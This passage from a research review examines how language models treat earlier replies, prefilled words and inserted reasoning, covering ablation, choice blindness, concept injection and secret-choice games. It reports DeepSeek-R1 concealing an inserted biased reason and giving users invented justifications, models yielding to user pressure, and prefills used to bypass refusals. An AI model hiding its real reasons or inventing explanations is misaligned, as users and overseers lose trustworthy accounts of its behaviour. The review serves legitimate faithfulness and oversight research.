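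Huang and colleagues also tested removal on 350 real conversations by replacing earlier replies with the words "Response provided" and telling the model what this meant. A GPT-5 judge rated the resulting responses somewhat lower in quality but about equally relevant. One reason for the small loss is that 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained requests. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping it in full.

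The logged replies in that test came from other assistants. When the test used each model's own earlier replies instead, two of the four models did better with those replies removed. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP and later wanted t-SNE instead. The model kept a UMAP setting from the earlier code, which caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when the earlier code was removed.

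Huang and colleagues found that removing earlier replies partly restored accuracy on mathematics problems given in pieces, but Li and colleagues found little effect on the same kind of problem. The two studies used different models, and Li and colleagues' results varied widely between models.

### Replacing one reply at a time

If removing everything helps in some conversations and hurts in others, a few replies may do most of the damage. Li and colleagues look for them with a method they call Turn Surgery. They replace one reply with "Acknowledged", leave everything before it unchanged, and replay the user's remaining messages while the model writes all later replies again. They repeat this for each reply except the last. The effect of replacing reply j in conversation i is

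Δᵢⱼ = score after the edit − original score of conversation i

They average the effects within each conversation, then across conversations:

average effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ Δᵢⱼ ]

Here n is the number of conversations and kᵢ is the number of edits in conversation i. Suppose one conversation has two edits, one of which turns failure into success, and another has eight edits that have no effect. The conversations' averages are 0.5 and 0, so the average effect is 0.25. Pooling all ten edits would give 0.1, because the longer conversation would count four times as much.

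Li and colleagues applied the method to 237 conversations in which the model had done well when given the full instruction but worse when given it in pieces. The average effect was +0.148, or +0.110 with all edits pooled. On average, an edit helped at 31.5% of positions, hurt at 10.8% and changed nothing at 57.6%. At least one edit helped in 151 conversations (63.7%), and more than one helped in 100 of these.

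The 63.7% combines two very different kinds of task. The paper reports the first and last rows of this table, and the middle row follows by subtraction.

| Scoring | Conversations | With at least one helpful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 157 | 76 (48.4%) |
| Graded (table captions and summaries) | 80 | 75 (94%) |
| All | 237 | 151 (63.7%) |

On a graded task, almost any rewording moves the score a little, so several edits will almost certainly include at least one improvement. Ignoring changes of 0.01 or less still leaves 72 of the 80. The original score on the right-or-wrong tasks was always zero and couldn't fall, so all the harmful edits must come from the graded tasks, where they make up about 32% of positions. If many of the edits only produced a different wording, we would expect scores to move often in both directions, as they do here. The 48.4% is therefore the more informative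 figure.

A reply's position was weakly correlated with the effect of editing it (−0.14), with edits to earlier replies helping slightly more. This difference is hard to interpret because an early edit makes the model rewrite more of the conversation.

Li and colleagues also examined the activations of Qwen3-14B. Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed the activations at later user messages more than edits that had no effect. The difference was small, and no other internal measure gave a consistent result across tasks.

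### How many reversals could be chance

In nearly half of the failed conversations that were scored as right or wrong, replacing a single reply led to success. But Li and colleagues picked these conversations because they had failed and tried about six edits on each, so some might have succeeded on a second run without any edit.

Suppose an unedited rerun of a failed conversation succeeds with probability p. The probability of at least one success in k independent tries is

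1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With six tries, this gives 26% for p = 5% and 47% for p = 10%. If each rerun of a failed conversation had a one in ten chance of succeeding, edits with no effect could produce nearly the reported 48.4%. The average p needed to reach that rate is somewhat higher if p varies between conversations.

A rate of 10% is plausible. Laban and colleagues ran the same tasks repeatedly at temperature zero and measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. For GPT-4o, the gap was about 3 points with the full instruction and about 30 when it was split into pieces. Part of the larger gap may come from differences in the simulated user's messages, which Li and colleagues hold fixed. If all 195 losses they saw after replacing every reply were accidental, a similar number of the 595 failures, about a third, could have become successes by accident. The true rate should be lower,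 because the edit clearly hurt performance on Code and so some of the losses are probably real effects.

Li and colleagues' repeat runs are partly reassuring. They ran 60 edits, each from a different conversation, three times. Of these, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, and the other 17 had the same kind of effect in two. If an edit succeeded at random 10% of the time, its success would rarely repeat like this, since both reruns would succeed only 1% of the time.

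However, the repeat runs cover only the edited conversations. The original failure may have happened by chance, in which case the model would usually succeed with or without the edit. Selecting conversations that failed once makes such chance failures more common in the sample. In some of the 60 conversations, it may also be that no edit had any effect, and agreement between repeat runs of those conversations would not be evidence about reversals.

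A better control would keep the original reply, have the model rewrite everything after it, and repeat this several times:

effect of a reply = success rate with the reply replaced − success rate with the reply kept

Li and colleagues report no such unedited reruns, so the 48.4% is an upper estimate of how often a single reply caused a failure that replacing it would fix. The average of +0.148 is also an upper estimate, because it compares new scores with original scores selected for being low. The +0.027 from replacing every reply is smaller but more trustworthy, because Li and colleagues did not select those conversations for failure.

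### What replayed user messages leave out

In both experiments, the user's messages are unchanged from the original conversation. This isolates the effect of earlier replies on the model, but in a real conversation those replies also affect the user. A user who is told that Jay needs 3 hours may object, explain the melting or give up, and one who asks a question and gets only "Acknowledged" would probably ask it again. Li and colleagues state that their results do not account for such reactions.

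The recorded messages can also reflect replies that the experimenter has removed. Laban and colleagues' simulated user chooses and rephrases the next piece of information to fit the conversation. In an invented example, the model asks whether the 20 snowballs are per hour, and the user confirms it. Once the experimenter replaces the question with "Acknowledged", the model must guess what the user is confirming. Because the edit also makes the user's message harder to understand, it could make the removed reply look more useful than it was.

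Turn Surgery adds another mismatch, between the model's new replies and the recorded user messages. A new reply may ask a question that the user never answers, or solve the task before the user has finished describing it. This mismatch may grow as the model rewrites more replies.

Researchers could instead let a simulated user respond to the edited conversation, which would come closer to measuring a reply's total effect in normal use. But the user's messages would then differ between the original and edited conversations, so a change in the final answer could come from those messages as well as from the replaced reply.

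## Whether models notice an answer they did not give

In many of the experiments so far, researchers wrote words into the model's own turn and treated them as if the model had chosen them. A model that can tell the difference may react to how odd the text is, and the results are then weaker evidence of how it treats its real answers. For example, it may reject a swapped-in answer as a mistake, even though it would have relied on that answer if it had given it.

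Suppose a hypothetical model follows 60% of the swapped-in answers it doesn't notice and 10% of the ones it does notice. If it notices half of the swaps, it follows 35% of them overall (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%). In normal use there are no swaps to notice, so 35% would underestimate how much the model relies on its own answers.

The change rate and the follow rate therefore measure influence rather than detection, and text can influence a model that doesn't detect it. A model detects an edit to the extent that its statements about who wrote the text differ between edited and unedited conversations. Acknowledgement means that the model names the inserted text as a reason when asked to explain a later answer. A model can detect text without ever mentioning it.

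### Choice blindness in people

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice. Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the faces, and asked for reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that participants detected only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Detection was higher, at 33% to 50%, when researchers altered people's answers to moral and political questions.

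Wu ran a similar test on people comparing chatbot replies, a task developers pay for because they train models on the results. Each of 50 participants chose the better of two replies in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected.

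Objections are an imperfect measure of detection, though, because nine participants who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The swap also didn't always influence what people wrote. In 69 trials without an objection, the justification fitted the reply the participant had chosen, and in 42 it fitted the substitute. The other 71 justifications were too vague to tell. Participants may have had only a slight preference in many trials, since they agreed with the existing human labels for these pairs only 56% of the time.

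### Telling a model that it preferred the other reply

Wu then tested 15 language models as judges on 200 pairs of replies. In the first turn, the model chose reply A or B and gave its reasons. The user's next message depended on the condition. If the model had chosen B, the messages were:

| Condition | The user's next message | Claim about the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | "Great, so you preferred Response A", with a request to elaborate | False |
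| Pressure | The user thinks A is much better and suggests reconsidering | None that is false |
| Control | "Great, so you preferred Response B", with a request to elaborate | True |

The control uses the same wording as the misattribution, so a difference between them should come from the false claim and not from asking the model to justify itself again. GPT-4o-mini classified each response as detecting the false claim, accepting it, or ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also classified the responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 95.8% of the misattribution trials.

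Nine of the 15 models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, which Wu describes as near-perfect detection. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The models had a large advantage over the human participants because their true first answer was still in the context. They could check the user's claim against it, whereas the people had to rely on memory. The 9% detection rate in people is therefore not comparable to the near-perfect rates in most models. The experiment also differs from an answer ablation because it leaves the stated answer unchanged and tests the effect of a false report about it.

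Accepting the claim doesn't prove that a model failed to notice the error either. The user asks what makes A stronger, and a model may list A's strengths just to comply. Some responses went further. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first chose B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the misattribution, it wrote that its choice was A, praised A for staying focused, and criticised B for a confusing tangent. It detected the other 99 of the pilot's 100 misattributions.

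Wu reports that acceptance was more common when the model's first preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if human annotators had rejected the reply the model chose. This measures disagreement with people, and a model can disagree with people and still be very sure. The log-probabilities that Kumaran and colleagues used would measure the strength of a preference more directly.

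### When the first turn contains only a label

In another condition, the models gave the label A or B in the first turn without reasons. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all the false claims.

The abstract presents the rise "from near-zero to over 50%" as a general result, but it describes DeepSeek-R1. Wu concludes that some models only compare the user's claim with their earlier text, while others reread the two replies. The first half of this explanation is doubtful, because a label of B contradicts "you preferred Response A" as directly as a paragraph of reasons does. A model that only compared the claim with its earlier text should still have detected the error.

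Longer reasons may instead make the contradiction harder to overlook, or give the model arguments to repeat. Models may also have weaker preferences when they answer without writing out reasons. Six models did well with a bare label, but it is unclear whether they used the label or judged the two replies again and disagreed with the user. Hiding the label, as Kumaran and colleagues hid the first answer, would show which they did.

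### A corrected error in the pressure condition

A coding error added a false claim about the model's choice to the pressure messages sent to the first two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Wu corrected the error for the remaining 13 models and left the first two out of the summary of this condition. The error did not affect the misattribution and control conditions.

Among the 13 models with the correct messages, the median acceptance rate under pressure was 91.4%. Acceptance here is closer to a change rate, because the user states an opinion and makes no false claim about the past. Models that reliably corrected a false report of their choice still gave up that choice when the user disagreed with it. Wu therefore reasonably attributes the change to compliance and not to an inability to find the earlier answer. Reliably detecting false reports does not keep a model from changing its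 answer. However, a preference between two replies is easier to give up than a fact, and there may be no correct answer to defend.

### How a model could detect a real swap

After a real swap, the conversation no longer contains the original answer, but the model can still compare the answer in the text with what it would have been likely to write. The activations just before the reply are the same whether the model or an experimenter supplies the next word, and the model can use them when processing later tokens. An answer that was very unlikely at that point probably came from someone else.

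Suppose a model answers A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, where p is above one half, and an experimenter swaps the answer in half of the conversations. The model does best by calling B a swap and A genuine. In a swapped conversation, B appears whenever the model originally picked A, which has probability p. In an unedited conversation, A appears with the same probability. Without other clues, the model can therefore be right with probability at most p.

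Even with perfect access to its own probabilities, a model can identify at most 60% of conversations correctly if p is 0.6, and 99% if p is 0.99. Here p is the probability that the software samples from, which can be much higher than a calibrated confidence, as it was for Gemma 3 12B. A swap could therefore be detectable even on a question the model often gets wrong.

Replaced answers are easier to notice in some studies than in others. A wrong number in the even-number task is easy to recognise as unlike the model's own output, because the model always gets that task right. One of Armstrong's two forced answers is usually very unlikely too. In Garcia's conflicting chains, the answer line also contradicts the steps, which gives the model a further clue. But an error is weak evidence of tampering if the model often makes such errors itself.

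To measure detection, researchers also have to count false alarms. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks eight models whether any of their earlier text came from someone else and scores them by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of edited conversations flagged + share of unedited conversations not flagged)

A model that always claims tampering flags every edited conversation but also every unedited one, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. This matters because the wording of the question can make a model more likely to claim tampering. One prompt in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* explains that someone may have tampered with the transcript, while another only asks whether the model wrote every word.

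### Asking a model whether it meant a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude models recognise words they did not choose. The user shows Claude a sentence, such as "Rain pattered softly against the windowpane", and asks what word it thinks of. The experimenter then inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. Developers call text inserted into a model's turn a prefill. The user next asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

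Claude models typically reply that the word was an accident. They could conclude this by recomputing which word they would have chosen, or by checking the activations from before the reply, which already contain a prediction of the next word. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's intention. If models check it, changing those earlier activations should change whether they accept the word as their own, even though the text stays the same.

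To change them, Lindsey needed a direction in the activations that stands for bread. The steps were:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before the reply.
2. Subtract the average activations for 100 other words.
3. Return to the conversation with the inserted word and add a multiple of this difference to the activations at the tokens of the sentence.

This is called concept injection. Lindsey repeated the test on 50 random sentence-word pairs, with five injection strengths and a range of layers. Lindsey measured the apology rate, the share of trials in which the model disowned the word. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses.

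In Claude Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept lowered the apology rate. The model more often claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason why it had come to mind. The effect appeared only in some layers and was strongest slightly past the middle of the model.

Lindsey used two controls to rule out simpler explanations. The first injected the concept for a random other word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The second injected the matching concept later, at the tokens of the question about whether the model meant the word, to test whether having the concept present anywhere is enough. The later injection did not lower the apology rate in the same way, so the activations from before the inserted word matter.

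Lindsey plots the apology rates but does not give the numbers in the text. Among the Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the largest reductions, measured against whichever control had the lower apology rate. Many other models had smaller reductions. Each model's result is its best over all the strengths and layers. With only 50 pairs, picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the effect and could explain some of the small reductions.

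The success rate of about 20% that Wu cites from the same work comes from a different test. The user tells Opus 4.1 that an experimenter may inject a thought, and the model has to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept. The 20% rate is for the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one.

### Checking an intention or recomputing it

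The experiment is good evidence that earlier activations influence whether a model disowns a word, but weaker evidence that the model looks up a stored intention. The injection changes the activations at the sentence, and a model that works out its word again must also use those activations. If they make the sentence seem related to bread, recomputation could lead to "bread" as well.

Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, which rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the injection overwrote the sentence. The injection could still have shifted the model's understanding of the sentence towards bread while leaving it able to copy the words. Lindsey accepts that there are possibilities between recomputing from the raw text and reading a finished prediction.

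All the conditions use inserted words, so the apology rate doesn't show how often a model would disown a word it had chosen. The question may also encourage apologies, because it offers "an accident" as an explanation. Asking it after genuine replies would give the false alarm rate. The inserted words were random, so a model could flag them with only a rough sense of what it would have written. A plausible wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is harder to flag.

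Lindsey stresses that these abilities are "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Each experiment used only one or a few prompts, models never encounter concept injection in training, and a direction meant to represent bread may also represent other things. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is that models have separate mechanisms with narrow uses, since the best layer for this test differed from the best layer for reporting injected thoughts. A mechanism for recognising prefills would be useful because people use prefills to get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, and developers train models to resist this.

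The experiment implies that in answer ablation, the activations that remain after an edit can reveal the edit. But it does not measure the inserted word's influence, because no later task depended on that word.

### Inserting a reason into a model's reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, tested three open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning in a separate section before the answer. They inserted a hint into this section and let the model continue from there. In the same conversations, they measured whether the hint influenced the model's answer and whether the model acknowledged that influence.

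The 50 questions asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each had an item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The hint was an instruction to leave this item out, with a reason. The reason was hatred of humans in an extreme hint, and pseudoscientific groups' use of Einstein's name in a plausible one. When the model left the item out, the user asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

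| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Extreme hint acknowledged | Plausible hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints reduced the rate at which the models listed the item by 56 to 93 percentage points. (The paper's text gives a range of 73 to 92, which leaves out the smallest drop in its table.) Each model produced 100 responses per question and condition, so chance explains very little of these drops.

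Hao and colleagues' result supports the claim that text in the reasoning section can change the answer. They conclude more broadly that reasoning causes answers and is not just an explanation made up afterwards. The result doesn't establish this, because the hints contain a direct order ("NO Einstein"), and a model may obey such an order even if its usual reasoning has little effect on its answers.

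### Why the models rarely named the hint

The models seldom acknowledged the extreme hints and usually gave other reasons, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. To count as an acknowledgement, a response had to give the reason in the hint and present it as the model's own. A language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators in 93.6% of 500 cases.

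As a control, Hao and colleagues inserted an uncontroversial reason for leaving out an item that didn't belong in the list, such as that Newton did not live in the 20th century. The models gave the inserted reason in over 95% of responses, which shows that the classifier can recognise an acknowledgement. But the models may not have been reporting their earlier reasoning, because anyone asked why Newton isn't on the list would give the same reason without having read the inserted one.

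A model can only acknowledge a hint that it can still read. Some chat software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and a model would then have to guess what it contained. In the sample conversations, DeepSeek-R1 evidently could read its earlier reasoning. It recalled, in its new reasoning, the decision to exclude Einstein out of resentment towards humanity and continued, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." It then gave the user academic reasons. Qwen3-235B acknowledged 71% of the plausible hints but only 18% of the extreme ones, which suggests that it could often read the extreme hints but withheld them.

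The instructions may have encouraged this. In the sample conversations, Hao and colleagues told the model that its reasoning section was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. The model may have received the same instruction in the main experiment, because one of the acknowledgements they quote from it also mentions a private section "which you can't see". A model that keeps its reasoning private is partly following instructions, but those instructions don't require it to invent a false reason.

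The acknowledgement rates also depend on which responses the researchers counted. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they also report asking it for all 30,000 responses with a hint. If the rates cover every response, they include cases in which the model had listed the item and had no omission to explain. With plausible hints, DeepSeek-R1 omitted the item in only 56.4% of responses. Its acknowledgement rate among those could then be as high as 35.3 / 56.4 ≈ 63%. With extreme hints, the same correction raises the rate only from 5.1% to about 7%, so the main finding still holds.

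The researchers also looked for signs of non-disclosure in Qwen3-8B's activations, using a direction associated with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Just before the model began its explanation, the activations averaged +0.250 along this direction when the model went on to hide the hint and −0.291 when it acknowledged it. Only about 50 of the 5,000 responses (1.0%) acknowledged the hint, so the comparison relies on a small sample. The difference is also a correlation, and without editing the activations along this direction, the researchers can't show that sycophancy caused the false explanations.

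### Whose decision the model takes it to be

In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, Hao and colleagues put the same extreme hint in three places and asked for the five most important American presidents. The model left out Lincoln every time, but its account of the omission varied.

| Position of the hint | Whose decision it was, in the model's reasoning | Explanation to the user |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user's | The user asked for it |
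| System prompt | An "assistant" with private notes | Invented historical criteria |
| Model's reasoning | Its own | Invented historical criteria |

These few conversations with one model can only illustrate the point. They fit the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that attributing an answer to another model removed the bias towards it, in that the apparent source of a text affects how a model treats it. But here the hint changed the list wherever it appeared, and only the attribution and the explanation differed.

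The hint inserted into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning strongly influenced the model, which adopted the decision as "my own" and never questioned where it came from. The model had therefore found the hint in the text, although it did not acknowledge it.

Under the scoring rule, a model that notices the hint was inserted may get no credit for acknowledging the hint's influence. The rule requires the model to present the reason as its own, so the reply "Someone inserted that sentence, and it affected my list" would fail, even though it would be the most accurate explanation possible. The classifier's instructions omit this requirement, but they do require an explanation to admit the hint's influence and match the reason in the hint, so it is unclear whether such a reply would have passed. Researchers could measure detection separately by asking the model, in another copy of each conversation, whether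 it wrote the hint. They would also need unedited conversations, to count how often the model disowns reasoning it wrote.

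## Choices and answers that have not been stated

A researcher can only remove an answer that is in the text. Sometimes a later answer seems to depend on something the model never wrote down, such as a number the user asked it to pick and keep secret, or a verdict it reached before it began to reason. In these cases, the later answer can depend only on the text, the activations the model computes from it, and chance in token sampling. The activations can contain an unstated answer only if the text already determines it.

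### A secret number

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a guessing game to study unstated choices. The model reads ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." It replies "DONE". After a few yes/no questions, the user asks which option the model chose, and the model names one, such as 7.

A model's activations depend only on its fixed parameters and the tokens it has read, so every run with the same options and the same "DONE" is in exactly the same state at that point. If one run later names 7 and another names 3, the difference must have arisen afterwards. The users may have asked different questions, or the software may have drawn a different token for the final answer. Either way, the number is not evidence of a choice that one run had made at the start and the other had not.

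Shkolnikov illustrates this with the temperature setting. If the temperature is zero until the user asks for the number and above zero for the final answer, all the games are identical up to the last question, but the final answers can include any of the ten options.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it. It is the same error to treat reasons that a model gives afterwards as evidence that it had them when it chose. The error matters in research on deception, because a researcher who wrongly believes that a model secretly chose 7 would count a later answer of "3" as a lie.

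The argument rules out a secret choice that differs between identical runs, but the model could still secretly make the same choice in every run, since the list of options might make it favour 7 each time. The argument also relies on the reply being fixed. If the model could reply in its own words, two runs might differ in wording and therefore in state, and the wording might carry some information about the number.

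### Writing the choice into the text

Shkolnikov tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The test software writes "DONE" and the yes/no answers itself, so the model's sampling can't make the transcripts differ. At six points in the game, the software copies the conversation, adds a question about which option the model chose, and reads the probability the model assigns to each of the ten option numbers.

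When the text contained no choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. When the system prompt included "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the model gave option 8 about 99.9% of the answer probability. Each option also had a two-digit value. When the question asked for this value instead of the option number, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases.

In another test, the model sampled a choice and the software inserted it into the conversation. The model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of branches. A choice that began as a random draw could therefore be recovered once it was in the text.

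These high figures are to be expected, because a secret number has no correct value that could conflict with the number in the text, whereas the latitude questions had a right answer. The number in the system prompt is also secret only from the user, and the model reads it like any other instruction. Shkolnikov concludes that the models reliably retained a hidden choice when it existed. They retained it only in the sense that they could reread it in the text, so the result doesn't show that activations alone can store a random choice.

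A model could also deduce option 8 from the yes/no answers without having chosen anything, because by the end of the game it is the only option that fits them. For comparison, Shkolnikov includes a version in which another player chose and one in which the questions exclude no options.

The models' explanations also matched the text in their context. After a sampled choice entered the conversation, the models gave reasons for that choice. When the system prompt supplied both a choice and a reason (that the option was even-numbered), they repeated that reason. A model can therefore make up a reason after sampling a choice, even if the reason sounds like a memory.

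The study is a recent single-author preprint, but its central argument follows from how these models compute and hardly depends on the data. Shkolnikov preregistered this experiment and published corrections to it, including one that retracted an analysis that had matched the wrong records.

### Drifting goals, or no goal at all

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had earlier interpreted the same kind of game differently in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. One model secretly picks one of ten numbers or entities, such as animals, and a second model tries to guess it by asking yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the first model for the index of its target in the copy, so that the question stays out of the main game. They treat the model's probabilities for the ten indices as its internal belief at that turn.

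Their drift rate is the number of times the named target changes, divided by the number of turns.

| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

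The paper's introduction gives a range of 16.77% to over 50%, which does not match its table. In every condition with a reported figure, the named target changed at least once in 94% or more of the games. Luo and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty maintaining an unstated goal and lack stable internal representations that would keep it fixed.

Shkolnikov objects that the probe measures what the model favours after reading the latest questions and the probe itself. A change in that preference doesn't show that an earlier belief changed, because the model may never have had a target. When Shkolnikov repeated the probes with no choice in the text, the option the model named changed much as it had in Luo and colleagues' experiments. With a choice in the text, the drift rate fell to essentially zero. Luo and colleagues' abstract already makes an exception for targets in the context,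 but their results tables include no such condition.

The two papers agree that models name different targets at different points unless a target is in the text, but they disagree about whether the model ever had a target to drift from. Luo and colleagues define drift as a departure from the target the model originally selected, although their only evidence of an original target is the model's answer to an early probe.

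The point about identical states does not settle this on its own. Luo and colleagues ran the models without reasoning at temperature zero, so the list of options could have led a model to favour the same number every time. That would be a real preference, and it did change as the questions came in, but calling it a goal assumes that it also guided the model's answers to them.

A player with no target could produce similar drift rates if it gave arbitrary answers that always left at least one option possible, and named one of the remaining options when probed. A question that splits the options in half would exclude the previously named one about half the time, and a narrower question would do so less often. Most of the rates in the table are compatible with this. The 100% rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not, but naming a new number on every turn of every game doesn't look like a gradually drifting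 belief either.

GPT-4o's results are also consistent with playing without a target. The model that checked the games for contradictions found none in GPT-4o's answers, although GPT-4o changed the target it named at least once in every game.

The best evidence against reading the probe as a goal comes from a training experiment by Luo and colleagues. They penalized Qwen-2.5-14B during training for moving its probabilities for the ten options away from those at the first probe. The model then named the same number more steadily, and its drift rate fell from 37% to 14%. They see this training as a possible way to make models more consistent. However, the checker still found contradictions between the model's yes/no answers in 100% of the games, as it had before training, so the number it named evidently did not guide those answers.

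Training on the probe replies without this penalty had nearly the opposite effect. Contradictions fell to 14% of games, but the drift rate only to 32%. (The formula in the paper defines this measure as the share of games without contradictions, but the discussion treats the figures as the share with them.)

### Answers that the question determines

When a model chooses among equally good numbers, the choice has to come from chance, so two identical runs can't contain different choices until one appears in the text. Most questions don't require a random choice. For example, the model's judgment of whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible depends on the question and on what the model learned in training, which are the same in every run. The model's activations could therefore contain an answer before it writes one.

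Cox and colleagues looked for such answers in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In the four tasks, the models judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible, whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and whether an action is socially acceptable. The models reason in writing and then choose A or B. The order of the options is random, so a preference for one letter can't be mistaken for an answer.

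For each task, the researchers used 500 questions to find the direction in the activations that separates later yes answers from later no answers. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations just before the reasoning pointed in this direction. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random question the model later answers yes scores higher than a random one it later answers no. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

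On logical deduction, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. On the other three tasks, it was above 0.9 in all but one case, where it was 0.81. Cox and colleagues suggest that the results on logical deduction are weaker because the models work out those answers during the reasoning.

That explanation fits the averages across tasks better than it fits the individual models. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90%, the largest gain of any model, yet its answers were the easiest to predict (0.88). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning, and its answers were the hardest to predict (0.69). With 62% accuracy on a two-option task, it was probably guessing on many questions. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and a guess that depends on which token is sampled can't be in the activations beforehand, just as the secret number can't.

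A high AUC also does not prove that the activations contain a finished answer. Cox and colleagues checked which words their directions favour and found general concepts such as "impossible" and "inappropriate" alongside many meaningless fragments. They conclude that the models represent properties like implausibility, which determine the answer once the model applies them to the question. The models were also right on most questions, so predicting their answer is nearly the same as predicting the correct one. Testing the directions only on questions that a model got wrong would show which of the two they predict.

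Inserted reasoning can change a model's answer even when that answer is predictable in advance. On Cox and colleagues' questions about anachronisms, the AUC for predicting the models' answers in advance was close to 1, so the models could reach the answer without the reasoning. The researchers took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with "...". The models changed only 2% to 14% of their answers. When the researchers instead inserted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78%.

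### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether the direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it while the model wrote its reasoning. They report that this flipped more than half of the correct answers. The direction outperformed random directions most in the two largest models, mainly because random directions affected those models less.

The edit starts only after the prompt, so it doesn't change the activations in which the researchers had found the answer. The result therefore shows that this direction can sway the answer while the model reasons, but not that the model normally takes its answer from the activations before the reasoning. Editing only those earlier activations would test this more directly.

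The reasoning that led to flipped answers often made little sense. In one problem, limes are the cheapest fruit and papayas cost more than limes. The model repeated both facts, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. Cox and colleagues call this non-entailment, because the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. They call it confabulation when the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. For example, one model turned "Mel finished above Ada" into "Ada finished above Mel".

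The researchers argue that non-entailment is evidence that the edit doesn't work only by changing the reasoning, since the answer changed while the reasoning stayed largely correct. They used GPT-5-mini to sort the cases. In a random sample of 200, it found 40 cases of non-entailment, 47 of confabulation, and 108 incoherent cases, in which the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. When the researchers reran it on this sample, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. Incoherent cases became more common as the edit grew stronger, which suggests that much of the flipping came with general damage to the edited model's reasoning.

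The method worked much less well on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its answers were clearly harder to predict on every task except anachronisms, and adding the direction flipped barely more answers than adding random directions. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models do more of the necessary computation in their written reasoning. One model is little evidence for that explanation, but it shows that results from instruction-tuned models may not carry over to reasoning models.

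### When a model works out its confidence

A model asked how confident it is in an answer could assess the answer at that point, or it could already have done so while reading or writing it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested which of these happens, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The model reads a trivia question, its own earlier answer, and then an instruction to rate its confidence using one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

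The line break right after the answer is the important position because it comes before the request for a rating. Any assessment of the answer at that position therefore cannot depend on the request.

The researchers copied the activations at the line break from one question (the donor) into the run for another (the recipient). The recipient's question and answer stayed the same. If these activations represent confidence, the rating should move towards the donor's. If they only represent what the answer is about, the donor's confidence shouldn't matter. Crossing high and low confidence gives four conditions:

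| | High-confidence donor | Low-confidence donor |
|---|---|---|
| **High-confidence recipient** | Control | Rating should fall |
| **Low-confidence recipient** | Rating should rise | Control |

The controls show how much any foreign activations disturb the rating. Each row uses the same 400 recipients in both columns. Only 221 low-confidence questions were available, so some appear more than once. The researchers also matched donors and recipients by question and answer length.

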